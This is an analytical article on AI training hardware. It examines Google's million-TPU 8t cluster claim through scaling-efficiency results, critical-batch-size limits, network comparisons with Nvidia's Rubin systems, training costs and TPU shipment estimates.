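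One older result looks much better. NVIDIA completed the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 training benchmark in 10.9 minutes on 3,584 GPUs in 2023 and in 3.4 minutes on 11,616 GPUs in 2024. That is 99% scaling efficiency, but the runs were a year apart, so software improvements could have offset scaling losses.

### What Google has measured

Google's largest published test dates from November 2023. *Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job* (Anantharaman, 2023) describes a job on 50,944 TPU v5e chips in 199 pods. Google tested models with 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion weights, using data parallelism between pods over the Jupiter network.

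On the full cluster, the job reached 5.32 exa-operations per second using 8-bit integers, or about 27% of the 8-bit peak. Anantharaman doesn't state a scaling efficiency, but his other figures allow a rough estimate. The best single-pod run had an MFU of 66.86% in 16-bit arithmetic, and switching to 8-bit made training 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. One pod could therefore have reached 80–94% of its 16-bit peak speed. The full cluster reached 53% of its 16-bit peak, so its scaling efficiency was perhaps 57–66%. The true figure could be higher, since the best single-pod model may not be the one that ran on all 199 pods.

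The engineers also found problems that smaller jobs don't have:

- Loading training data from storage began to slow the job at 64 pods.
- Transfers between the chips and their host servers grew with the number of pods.
- Loading a separate checkpoint into every pod would have taken about 40 minutes. Having one pod load it and pass it to the others cut the calculated time to 16 seconds.
- Start-up time grew almost in proportion to the number of chips, a case where near-linear scaling is bad news.

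Google fixed or reduced the first three problems. A million-chip job would be 20 times as large and would probably reveal more of them. TPU 8t's network is much faster, though. The 2023 cluster had only about 25 gigabits per second per chip between pods, a sixteenth of Virgo's reported rate.

The clearest efficiency figures are for Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU. Lohmeyer (2024), in *Announcing the general availability of Trillium, our sixth-generation TPU*, reports 99% efficiency for GPT-3 on 3,072 chips, 94% for GPT-3 on 6,144, and 99% for Llama-2-70B on 9,216. These figures use a baseline of 1,024 chips in four pods, which already exchange data over Jupiter. For GPT-3 compared with a single pod, Lohmeyer says only that efficiency stayed above 90%. A chart in the same post labels the GPT-3 comparison as weak scaling.

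| Chip | Model | Chips | Published result | Chips needed to reach a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 16–128 billion weights | 50,944 | 27% of 8-bit peak | 20 times as many |
| Trillium | GPT-3 175B | 3,072 | 99% scaling efficiency | 326 times |
| Trillium | GPT-3 175B | 6,144 | 94% scaling efficiency | 163 times |
| Trillium | Llama-2-70B | 9,216 | 99% scaling efficiency | 109 times |

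GPT-3 training lost about 5% in efficiency when the cluster doubled from 3,072 to 6,144 chips. If every further doubling caused the same loss, efficiency at a million chips would be about 64%. The Llama-2 result doesn't show this decline, so the estimate only illustrates how losses of a few percent per doubling would add up.

Google also extrapolated from a much smaller test in 2024, when Lohmeyer wrote in a post that its infrastructure could scale one training job to "hundreds of thousands of accelerators". The largest test in that post used 9,216.

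The newest MLPerf results don't show how training speed scales on TPU 8t. Google's entry in the June 2026 round ran on Nvidia hardware, and its ten November results used Ironwood and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs (Google, 2026). MLPerf clusters are also far smaller than a Virgo fabric. The largest cluster in Nvidia's list of its June records had 8,192 GPUs (NVIDIA, 2026). In November, Nvidia reached 10,240 in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, according to Schilling (2026).

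Google may have better internal evidence from training Gemini 2.5 across several data centers, but its public reports on that run don't give a scaling efficiency.

### Too many chips for one batch

Weak scaling can't continue forever with the same model. A job with a batch of 4 million tokens on 9,216 chips would need a batch of about 430 million tokens on a million of the same chips.

Suppose a million TPU 8t chips sustain $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, about 40% of their 8-bit peak, while training a mixture-of-experts model that uses 200 billion of its weights for each token. At six operations per active weight, each token takes $1.2 \times 10^{12}$ operations, so the cluster processes about 2.1 billion tokens per second.

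A ten-second step would leave plenty of time for traffic between sites, but it would use 21 billion tokens. Even a training set of 100 trillion tokens would then last only 4,800 steps, which is very few weight updates.

A batch of 100 million tokens gives a more reasonable million steps, but each takes only 0.048 seconds of computation. If the model has a trillion weights in total and trains at eight sites, each sending 100 terabits per second, exchanging the gradients takes 0.35 seconds, including signal delay, as in the earlier example. Even if the exchange overlaps perfectly with the backward pass, the chips compute for only about 13% of the time, and the whole run takes 4.2 days.

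A single Virgo fabric of 134,000 chips would need about the same time as the million-chip cluster, so the other 866,000 chips would add almost no speed. The single fabric would take 0.36 seconds to compute each batch, long enough for the much faster exchanges inside one data center to finish during the computation.

### The critical batch size

Whether larger batches could solve this depends on how much a model learns from them. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the best direction for changing the weights. With few examples, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch improves it a lot. Once the estimate is accurate, adding examples hardly changes it. The critical batch size is roughly where this transition happens.

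Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 for the improvement from one step:

$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + b_{\text{crit}}/b}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the reduction in the model's loss from one training step, $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the reduction from an infinitely large batch, $b$ is the batch size and $b_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical batch size. At the critical size, a step achieves half of the maximum reduction. With a batch ten times that size, it achieves 91%, which is less than twice the progress.

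Recent measurements suggest that the critical size for language models is in the millions of tokens and grows with the amount of training data. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured it directly, using copies of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, saved partway through training. The researchers trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes and found the largest batch that did no noticeable harm. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and leveled off at around 17 million tokens, with similar results for both models.

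*Power Lines* (2025) also finds that the critical size grows as a power of the number of training tokens, $D$. It quotes an earlier fit, from a model with 302 million weights:

$$b_{\text{crit}} = 22.91 \times D^{0.47}$$

For 100 trillion tokens, this gives a critical size of about 87 million. A critical size of 21 billion would require $D$ to be about $10^{19}$, or 100,000 times as much data.

The fit may somewhat underestimate the critical batch size. For 10.4 billion training tokens, it predicts 1.2 million tokens, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens with that much data and found almost no difference in the best loss. Still, extrapolating the fit from billions of training tokens to 100 trillion could give an estimate that is too low or too high. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale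 Pre-training?* (2026) says the cost of experiments has severely limited research on the related question of which batch size gives the best final model.

The table applies the formula to the example, with a critical size of 87 million and chips that never wait for data:

| Batch | Time per step | Progress per step, share of maximum | Data needed for equal progress | Time on a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
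| 100 million | 0.048 s | 53% | 100 trillion tokens | 13 hours |
| 1 billion | 0.48 s | 92% | 580 trillion | 3.2 days |
| 21 billion | 10 s | 99.6% | About 11,000 trillion | About 2 months |

Larger batches keep the chips busy, but mostly with redundant work. Throughput in tokens per second would scale almost linearly in all three rows, while the time to train an equally good model would rise from hours to months. These numbers are rough. Merrill and colleagues found that the usual estimate of the critical batch size from gradient noise, which rests on the same theory, was far too low.

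Server maker HPE demonstrated the effect at a small scale. In the June MLPerf round, it trained a model with 405 billion weights on one rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs. Shortening the warm-up phase at the start cut the training time from 475 minutes to 158. Using a smaller batch as well cut it to 50 minutes.

### Limits on data movement and delay

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could get if it had to finish in three months. They built a model of training on Nvidia GPUs that searches for the fastest way to split each job, assuming that no hardware fails.

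The first limit comes from moving data, both between chips and inside them. As more chips share a matrix calculation, each gets a smaller piece. The arithmetic in a piece shrinks faster than the data it needs, so the chip eventually spends more time fetching numbers than multiplying them. On an H100, Nvidia's main training chip of 2022, this happens when the matrices are smaller than about 896 × 896. The same calculation for TPU 8t gives about 1,450 × 1,450 in 8-bit arithmetic, so TPU 8t reaches this limit while its pieces are still larger.

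The second limit is latency. Layers have to run in order, and so do training steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each matrix multiplication, with its communication, takes at least 9 microseconds. A model with $L$ blocks of layers needs two of these per block in each direction. Training on $D$ tokens with a batch of $b$ therefore takes at least

$$t_{\min} = 4 L \times 9\ \mu\text{s} \times \frac{D}{b}$$

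With 100 blocks, each training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Training on 100 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million therefore takes at least 25 hours, regardless of the number of chips. A million TPU 8t chips could do the arithmetic in 13 hours, so they would be idle for nearly half of the run. Batches of 100 million tokens would reduce the minimum to one hour.

For three-month runs on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that linear scaling ends at about $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations, or $7 \times 10^{28}$ for mixture-of-experts models. They count scaling as linear until utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. Latency makes runs larger than about $2 \times 10^{31}$ operations impossible. They stress that estimates like these could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100.

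A million TPU 8t chips at the rate assumed above would perform about $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations in three months. That is right at the first limit, which applies to H100s linked at high speed only in groups of eight. With links that fast between all the GPUs, linear scaling would continue to $4 \times 10^{29}$. TPU 8t has fast links among 9,600 chips, so it should do better than the H100 system. However, the model doesn't include slower links between distant sites.

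This analysis therefore suggests that near-linear scaling to a million chips is feasible for a very large model that trains for months, but much less feasible for a moderate-sized model meant to finish training in a day.

### Ways around the limits

#### Larger models

The obvious solution is to give the chips more work per token. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per weight. By that rule, a run of $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations would suit a dense model (one that uses every weight for every token) with about 13 trillion weights. A batch of 100 million tokens would then take about three seconds instead of 0.048.

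But the model would also have 13 times as many gradients as the trillion-weight model in the example. In dense models, computing time and gradient traffic are both proportional to the number of weights, so a larger model hides signal delay without reducing the bandwidth needed between sites. Much of the improvement over the example comes from using a dense model instead of a mixture of experts.

In its TPU v4 tests, Google increased model size in proportion to the square root of the number of chips, so that each model could train on the recommended amount of data in about 50 days. Utilization was 44–56%. Under the same rule, a model for a million chips would be about 13 times as large as one for 6,144 chips.

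The model's shape also matters, because wider models with fewer layers split more easily across chips and have fewer steps that must happen in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how much this design reduces model quality.

#### Larger useful batches

Merrill and colleagues showed that training can start with small batches and increase them as the critical batch size rises. They trained a model with 1 billion weights in 43% fewer steps and got a slightly lower loss. In a million-chip job, many chips would therefore be of little use early in the run.

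How far batches can grow is the most important unknown in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis. They assume that the critical batch size grows with total training compute to the power of 1/6. If the power is about 1/3, as researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported, linear scaling on H100s would end at $3 \times 10^{33}$ operations instead of $2 \times 10^{28}$. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. The fit quoted in *Power Lines* falls between the two, with a power of about 0.24 if training data grows with the square root of compute, as in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rule of thumb.

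#### Less frequent synchronization

Methods such as DiLoCo remove most of the waiting between sites by having them exchange updates only occasionally. With eight sites, each could train on batches of 100 million tokens that take 0.38 seconds to compute, and the cluster would process tokens at nearly its full speed.

Training across eight sites would still bring diminishing returns from more data per step, because the sites together would use 800 million tokens in the time one step takes, and their updates would partly repeat one another. Google's much smaller experiments showed little loss in quality, but nobody has shown publicly that eight sites of 125,000 chips learn eight times as fast as one.

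#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Generating the attempts, called sampling, can take much of the computing time. This work is easy to divide because copies of the model can work on different tasks without exchanging gradients, and they only need new weights from time to time. Sending a trillion weights at one byte each means moving 8 terabits to each site, which takes less than a second at 10 terabits per second.

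MLPerf added a test of this kind in November 2026. According to the Chinese financial news report *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (东方财富网, 2026), 640 Ironwood chips reached the target on a coding benchmark in 18.02 minutes. The chips generated code and trained a model on it at the same time, and the training chips spent less than 3% of their time waiting.

Sampling could plausibly keep a million chips busy at several sites, with throughput growing almost linearly. The same batch-size limit would still apply to the chips that update the weights, so more attempts wouldn't always mean faster learning. But Gupta and Mugazambi describe TPU 8t as a chip for large-scale pre-training, the stage before reinforcement learning. They list sampling as a primary workload of TPU 8i, which the million-chip claim doesn't cover.

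## Is this an advantage over Nvidia's systems?

Most AI developers outside Google train on Nvidia's GPUs. The newest is Rubin, which Nvidia sells together with a processor called Vera as the Vera Rubin platform. In an April headline, Tom's Hardware presented Google's million-chip clusters as an advantage over Nvidia's chips.

### The case for Google

The article concedes that TPU 8t is slower than Nvidia's Rubin. Rubin's peak speed for training is 35 petaFLOP/s in FP4, compared with 12.6 for TPU 8t. Rubin also has a third more memory and reads it 3.4 times as fast. But the article argues that the speed of the whole group matters more than the speed of one chip, because training takes thousands of chips. A superpod connects 9,600 TPUs, while Nvidia's current GPUs "top out at 576" over NVLink, Nvidia's counterpart to ICI.

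That argument is about the superpod. The article lists the million chips among Google's specifications but doesn't compare them with any Nvidia system of that size.

Ron Westfall of HyperFrame Research made a similar point to TechTarget. He said that Nvidia designs NVLink for very low latency within one rack, and that data going between racks crosses a conventional network, which adds delay. ICI connects two petabytes of memory in Google's superpod. A Vera Rubin rack has about 21 terabytes, so Nvidia would need roughly 100 racks to match that amount. Westfall is right about the superpod, but a million-TPU cluster has about 104 superpods, and data going between those also crosses a conventional network.

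Chirag Dekate, an analyst at Gartner, told the same publication that the two companies are making different trade-offs. Nvidia builds systems that many kinds of customers can run, while Google builds TPUs mainly for itself and for experts who know the architecture. He added that specialized chips will "always" outperform general-purpose ones. Nvidia's Rubin has a much higher peak speed per chip than Google's TPUs, but his claim could be true of cost or power.

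xpu.pub also concludes that Google keeps its advantage in scaling up. It points out that Google deploys training TPUs only in big pods, whereas Nvidia still has to serve customers who want eight GPUs. But it also says that TPU 8 needs large gains over Ironwood to rival Rubin's raw speed, and that Google has published too little to judge whether it has them.

### Is Nvidia's limit 576 GPUs or 72?

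The largest NVLink group in Nvidia's current Rubin systems is a single 72-GPU rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia confirmed on 17 November 2026 that the rack has shipped.

Tom's Hardware doesn't say where 576 comes from, but there are three possible sources. Nvidia gave it as the maximum number of GPUs that NVLink could connect when it announced its previous GPU generation, Blackwell, in 2024. It is also the number of GPUs in a DGX SuperPOD, which Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* describes as eight NVL72 racks. Each rack is a separate NVLink group, and a slower network connects the racks. Nvidia has also planned a system called NVL576, which would connect eight racks optically into one NVLink group.

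The plans for larger groups may be in trouble. In July, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) relayed claims by SemiAnalysis about three of them:

- Kyber NVL144, a rack with 144 of next year's Rubin Ultra GPUs, has slipped from 2027 to 2028. Its GPUs communicate through a circuit board with a reported 78 layers, nearly a square meter in area, which is hard to manufacture. Using cables instead would take more than 20,000 of them.
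- Nvidia has canceled a stopgap that joined two NVL72 racks back to back, because its largest customers didn't want to run two linked cabinets as one unit.
- NVL576 will probably also be late, or ship only in small numbers, until its optical technology matures.

Nvidia replied that "our roadmap is intact", without saying whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026) cites suppliers in Taiwan who expected little effect on Nvidia's chip plans or market position. Later that month Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised very large volumes of Vera Rubin but didn't address the reports, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Tom's Hardware).

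If SemiAnalysis is right, 72 will remain the practical limit through 2027, and the April article understated Google's lead at this level by a factor of eight.

### The comparison at every level

Google also offers its Virgo network with Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, in a product called A5X. Vahdat and Lohmeyer say the network supports up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs in one data center and up to 960,000 across several sites, and Nvidia gives the same numbers.

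| Level | TPU 8t chips | Rubin GPUs | Peak FP4, TPU 8t | Peak FP4, Rubin | Which is faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 1 | 12.6 petaFLOP/s | 35 petaFLOP/s | Rubin, 2.8 times |
| Scale-up, current | 9,600 | 72 | 121 exaFLOP/s | 2.5 exaFLOP/s | TPU 8t, 48 times |
| Scale-up, with 576 GPUs | 9,600 | 576 | 121 exaFLOP/s | 20 exaFLOP/s | TPU 8t, 6 times |
| One data center | 134,000 | 80,000 | 1,690 exaFLOP/s | 2,800 exaFLOP/s | Rubin, 1.7 times |
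| Several sites | 1 million | 960,000 | 12,600 exaFLOP/s | 33,600 exaFLOP/s | Rubin, 2.7 times |

By Google's own figures, Virgo connects nearly a million Rubin GPUs, so clusters of about this size aren't unique to TPUs. The Rubin cluster would have about 2.7 times the total peak compute of a million TPU 8t chips, which about 360,000 Rubin GPUs would match. At 80,000 per data center, those GPUs would need five data centers, while the million TPUs would need at least eight.

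Needing more chips for the same work is a disadvantage in itself. If both kinds failed equally often, the million TPUs would have 2.8 times as many interruptions as the 360,000 GPUs. But TPUs may fail less often. Patel and colleagues say Google gives up some peak speed to keep its chips running longer.

Comparing peak figures also favors Nvidia. Patel and colleagues report that Blackwell GPUs reached only 70-odd percent of their advertised speed in tests designed to maximize speed, mainly because they can't get enough power to hold their highest clock speed. If Rubin reached 70% and TPU 8t reached 100%, 960,000 Rubin GPUs would still be almost twice as fast as a million TPUs.

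Google makes a stronger claim for its own chips than for GPUs. Enns says that Pathways and JAX join the TPUs into "a single training cluster", but says only that Virgo supports 960,000 GPUs. NVIDIA calls the GPUs a "multisite cluster" without naming any software that would run one job on all of them. So Google may have a software advantage at this scale, but neither company has published a result that shows this.

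### A torus against a switch

In an NVL72 rack, switches connect every GPU to every other. Each Rubin GPU can send 14.4 terabits per second (Tb/s) over NVLink, 50% more than a TPU 8t can send over ICI. A GPU can also direct all its bandwidth to any group of GPUs in the rack, whereas a TPU's bandwidth is split among six links, two along each axis of the torus.

This matters for tensor parallelism. When eight chips that share a matrix perform an all-reduce on one gigabyte, each has to send 1.75 gigabytes. TPUs in a ring along one axis use two of their six links, so the transfer takes at least 4.4 milliseconds. Rubin GPUs can use all their bandwidth and need about one millisecond. They also compute 2.8 times as fast, so they need to exchange data faster, but relative to their compute speed they still exchange it about 1.6 times as fast as the TPUs.

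The comparison reverses outside the rack. The next table covers all-to-all traffic, such as tokens going to a model's experts. Google's April posts don't give Virgo's speed per GPU, so the table assumes 0.8 Tb/s. The last two columns divide each rate by the chip's peak speed, because a faster chip needs data at a higher rate.

| Chips exchanging data | TPU 8t, per chip | Rubin, per chip | TPU 8t, per petaFLOP/s | Rubin, per petaFLOP/s |
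|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 TPUs or 72 GPUs | 3.2 Tb/s | 14.4 Tb/s | 254 Gb/s | 411 Gb/s |
| 512 | 1.6 Tb/s | 0.93 Tb/s | 127 Gb/s | 27 Gb/s |
| 9,600 | 0.6 Tb/s | 0.81 Tb/s | 48 Gb/s | 23 Gb/s |

The torus has its largest lead in the middle row, where it supplies nearly five times as much data per unit of computing as Rubin. Across a whole superpod, it supplies twice as much. If each GPU instead had 1.6 Tb/s of bandwidth outside its rack, Rubin would be about level with TPU 8t at 9,600 chips.

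Customers may also get less than a full superpod. A slice at Google's Ironwood limit of 2,048 chips would be 28 times the size of an NVL72 group, while all 9,600 chips would be 133 times the size. Even the slice would be far larger than anything Nvidia ships. Its network also costs less per chip to build than most switched networks, according to Patel and colleagues, because direct links need fewer switches and ports.

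### How much does the larger group help?

Developers have trained large models without large scale-up groups. Meta trained Llama 3 on servers where NVLink connected only eight GPUs, and still reached around 40% of the GPUs' peak speed.

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) says that before Nvidia had NVL72 racks, developers whose models didn't fit on eight GPUs had to use pipeline parallelism because the network between servers was slow. On a TPU pod, they could split a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over thousands of chips without pipeline parallelism.

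Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weights, gradients and optimizer data. The trillion-weight model from earlier sections would therefore need about 16 terabytes, which would just fit in the 21 terabytes of one NVL72 rack. A Virgo fabric with 80,000 Rubin GPUs could train about 1,111 copies, one per rack.

The Nvidia racks take longer to combine their gradients. With two terabytes of gradients spread over 72 GPUs, each GPU holds about 28 gigabytes and sends twice that to GPUs in other racks, which takes 0.56 seconds at 0.8 Tb/s. The same job takes about 0.03 seconds on TPUs, because each superpod first adds up the gradients from its own copies of the model over ICI.

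Suppose the model is again a mixture of experts with 200 billion active weights and batches of 100 million tokens. The GPUs' 8-bit peak is presumably half their FP4 peak. If they sustain 40% of that 8-bit peak, they compute a batch in 0.21 seconds, so an exchange of 0.56 seconds would leave them idle most of the time.

A pipeline largely solves this:

1. The developers divide the model's layers into five stages and give each stage its own rack. One copy now occupies 360 GPUs, and the experts in each layer still communicate over NVLink.
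2. Each GPU holds only 5.6 gigabytes of gradients. The exchange takes 0.11 seconds, which can fit inside the backward pass of 0.14 seconds.
3. The batch goes through the stages in small pieces, so that all five racks can work at once. The last rack has to wait at the start, and the first has to wait at the end.

With $p$ stages and $m$ pieces, the share of time that a simple pipeline leaves chips idle is

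$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

Each of the 222 copies gets about 450,000 tokens per step, or 55 sequences of 8,192 tokens. With five stages, the GPUs sit idle for 4/59 of the time, or about 7%. The 80,000 GPUs would then finish a step in about 0.23 seconds, compared with 0.36 seconds for 134,000 TPUs at the same 40% utilization.

In this example, the superpod's advantage matters less than the difference in chip speed. It would matter more for larger models. One copy of a model with ten trillion weights needs at least eight NVL72 racks but only about 8% of a superpod, and the pipeline gets longer. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, the limit of near-linear scaling was twenty times higher when fast links connected all the H100s instead of only groups of eight. The limit for 72-GPU groups should fall somewhere in between.

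A large scale-up group also saves engineering work. Patel and colleagues note that with 64 or 72 GPUs, developers can combine types of parallelism only in ways that fit that number, while a TPU slice can take thousands of shapes. Pipelines are hard to balance because every stage has to take about the same time.

### Nvidia's own networks and clusters

Nvidia's customers can build very large clusters without Virgo. Nvidia sells two kinds of scale-out network: InfiniBand, a low-latency design long used in supercomputers, and Spectrum-X, a version of Ethernet adapted to AI traffic.

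Nvidia's InfiniBand and Spectrum-X networks both now come with "photonic" switches, which have optical components built in beside the switch chip. When Nvidia announced these in March 2025, it listed an InfiniBand switch with 144 ports and a Spectrum-X switch with up to 512, each port running at 800 gigabits per second. By the formula for non-blocking networks, two layers could connect 10,368 GPUs with the InfiniBand switch or 131,072 with the Spectrum-X switch, close to Virgo's 134,000 chips. A third layer would allow far more than a million GPUs with Spectrum-X, but it would require more switches and add delay.

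In May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) said the photonic Spectrum-X switches were in production and would "enable million-GPU AI factories". "AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data center that runs AI. The term is as vague as Google's "cluster", because a million GPUs in one factory could be working on thousands of separate jobs.

Nvidia announced Spectrum-XGS in August 2025 for links between sites. It adjusts how fast GPUs send data according to the distance between sites, to avoid congestion on long links. Nvidia claimed this nearly doubles the speed of communication between GPUs at different sites. Spectrum-XGS can't shorten the signal delay, so a job spread over distant sites faces the same trade-offs on GPUs as on TPUs.

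The clusters that Nvidia's customers have built or announced by late 2026 include several on the scale of a Virgo fabric or larger:

- xAI's Colossus in Memphis had 100,000 GPUs on Spectrum-X in 2024, and the company said it would double that.
- Meta has tested training on 98,000 GPUs in several buildings, the example with the most detailed public measurements.
- Oracle announced Zettascale10 in October 2025, a design for up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs in several data centers.
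- Google's A5X goes up to 960,000 GPUs.

The last two are maximum sizes in product announcements, like Google's million TPUs. Meta's test is much stronger evidence, but it is about a tenth as large. OpenAI planned to deploy Vera Rubin "at scale" in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*.

Nvidia has responded publicly to competition from TPUs, but not specifically to the million-chip claim. In November 2025, after reports that more companies were considering TPUs, it said it was pleased by Google's success but was a generation ahead of the industry and had the only platform that runs every AI model. Patel and colleagues read this as an attempt to calm investors. The statement came five months before TPU 8t and emphasized versatility, without mentioning cluster size.

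### Cost per unit of training

For a buyer with a fixed budget, the amount of training each dollar buys matters more than the maximum cluster size. SemiAnalysis has published the most detailed independent estimates of this, but they cover Ironwood and Blackwell, the previous generations of Google's and Nvidia's chips.

Patel and colleagues estimated the total cost of ownership per hour of use, including hardware, power and hosting. For Google, an Ironwood chip costs about 44% less per hour than a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system. For an outside customer, who also pays Google's margin, it can cost up to 30% less than GB200 and 41% less than the newer GB300. The difference comes mainly from profit margins. Broadcom, which helps design TPUs, earns a large margin on the chip, but Nvidia earns a larger one on almost the whole system, including processors, switches and cables.

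Patel and colleagues then converted this into a cost per unit of useful training. They assumed that GB300 achieves 30% of its peak speed and Ironwood 40%, because skilled TPU users can tune their software and because Google's peak figures are more realistic. Their break-even points make it possible to see how much that assumption matters:

| Who pays | TPU utilization that matches GB300 at 30% | TPU saving if both reach 30% | TPU saving if TPU reaches 40% |
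|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15% | 50% | 62% |
| Anthropic, renting at an estimated $1.60 per hour | 19% | 37% | 52% |

TPUs come out cheaper either way, though the more striking figures depend on utilization rates that nobody outside these companies has measured.

Ibarra and colleagues provide measurements, but only for inference. In September 2026 they ran Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs, using 8-bit arithmetic. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on B200 and $0.276 on B300. At slower speeds, Ironwood produced up to 50% more tokens per dollar than B200.

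Ironwood did less well against Nvidia's GB300 racks, which have 72 GPUs. They delivered about 30% more per dollar in the middle of the range, helped by a serving technique that Google's software for outside customers didn't yet support. Nvidia also kept its lead when it used 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood doesn't speed up. Overall, the results support the view that TPUs are good value, but they come from inference, which depends much more on memory speed than training does.

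According to the specifications, one TPU 8t has 36% of a Rubin GPU's peak speed, so at equal utilization it is cheaper for training only if it costs less than 36% as much per hour. If TPU 8t reached 40% utilization and Rubin only 30%, the threshold would rise to 48%. At $1.60 per hour, Anthropic's estimated price for Ironwood, TPU 8t would be cheaper for training if Rubin cost more than $4.44 per hour in the first case or $3.33 in the second. TPU 8t's actual price may well be different.

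xpu.pub expects TPU 8 to be cheaper than Rubin for Google to deploy and operate. One reason is Google's choice of memory. TPU 8t uses HBM3E, an older type than Rubin's HBM4, and runs it more slowly than Ironwood did, which Tom's Hardware interprets as a way to cut costs and increase the share of usable chips. The article also quotes a Bank of America estimate that using two design partners, Broadcom and MediaTek, could cut Google's cost per chip by up to 30%. That may not help much with training, since MediaTek reportedly handles only TPU 8i.

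Competition from TPUs can also reduce what customers effectively pay for Nvidia's systems. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia GPUs because it could threaten to switch to TPUs, before it had deployed any. In their account, Nvidia prefers to lower such customers' effective costs by investing in them rather than by cutting its prices.

### Software and availability

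Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch and run them on Nvidia GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Google's million-chip claim relies on JAX and Pathways, which far fewer outside developers use. In April, Google began offering selected customers TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch programs directly on TPUs. Ibarra and colleagues report that it was still in private testing in early September, with an open-source release planned for October.

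TorchTPU won't remove all the work of switching to TPUs. According to Ibarra and colleagues, developers still need TPU-specific code to get high performance, and some models fit the hardware badly. Ironwood's matrix unit is a grid of 256 × 256 arithmetic circuits. The attention layers, in which a model relates tokens to one another, often use matrices only 64 or 128 wide. During that part of the calculation, a width of 64 leaves at least three-quarters of the grid idle, and a width of 128 leaves at least half idle. Nvidia's GPUs process smaller blocks, so much less of their capacity sits idle. A company can avoid this problem by designing its model for TPUs from the start, as Google does.

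Software for large clusters was a particular weakness for outside users. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues named the closed code for running jobs on many pods as one of the main things Google still had to release to challenge CUDA. Without that code, customers depend on Google to find and fix problems that appear only at large scale.

Nvidia was also ahead on delivery in late 2026. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that the largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Google's product page still listed TPU 8t as "Coming soon" at the time.

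Buyers can rent Nvidia's systems from many cloud providers or install them in their own facilities. Google has also started to sell TPUs outright, beginning with a deal for 400,000 Ironwood chips that Anthropic will run in its own facilities. But Patel and colleagues say Nvidia has invested in many smaller cloud companies, including CoreWeave, which gives them a reason not to offer TPUs.

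## Does a million-TPU cluster exist, and would frontier training use one?

A cluster of a million TPU 8t chips probably didn't exist in early December 2026. Cloud customers still couldn't rent the chip, shipment estimates suggest that Google had received far fewer than a million, and the best-known order for a million TPUs is largely for an older generation. Google could make and sell millions of TPUs without ever running a million of them as one training cluster, and as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the training runs of 2026 didn't need a cluster that large.

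### What Google has deployed

Google had planned to make TPU 8t generally available before the end of 2026. On 12 November, the Tom's Hardware article *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "Coming soon".

StorageReview's remark that deployments hadn't reached a million chips dates from around the launch, so it doesn't rule out later growth. *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026) covers a September presentation at SEMICON Taiwan, a chip industry event, where Google outlined the direction of its infrastructure, including how it links TPUs across several data centers. Despite its title, the article repeats the April claim and doesn't report a finished cluster.

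TPU shipments give a rough upper limit on cluster size. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates for Epoch AI that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, because Broadcom had moved to more powerful chips.

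Those totals allow a rough estimate of how many of the chips were TPU 8t. The chips average the equivalent of 2.5 H100s each. If Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, an Ironwood counts as about 2.3 H100s and a TPU 8t as about 3.2. One TPU 8t for every four Ironwoods would produce that average, which would mean about 160,000 TPU 8t chips. Both totals are rounded, though, so the real number could be anywhere from zero to about 400,000. In the second quarter the average was only about 2.1, which suggests that few or none of those chips were TPU 8t. So Broadcom had probably shipped well under a million TPU 8t chips by the end of the third quarter, and Google still has to install chips after they arrive.

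Some of Broadcom's output goes to other companies. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, on rising shipments of both Google's own TPUs and Ironwood for the AI company Anthropic.

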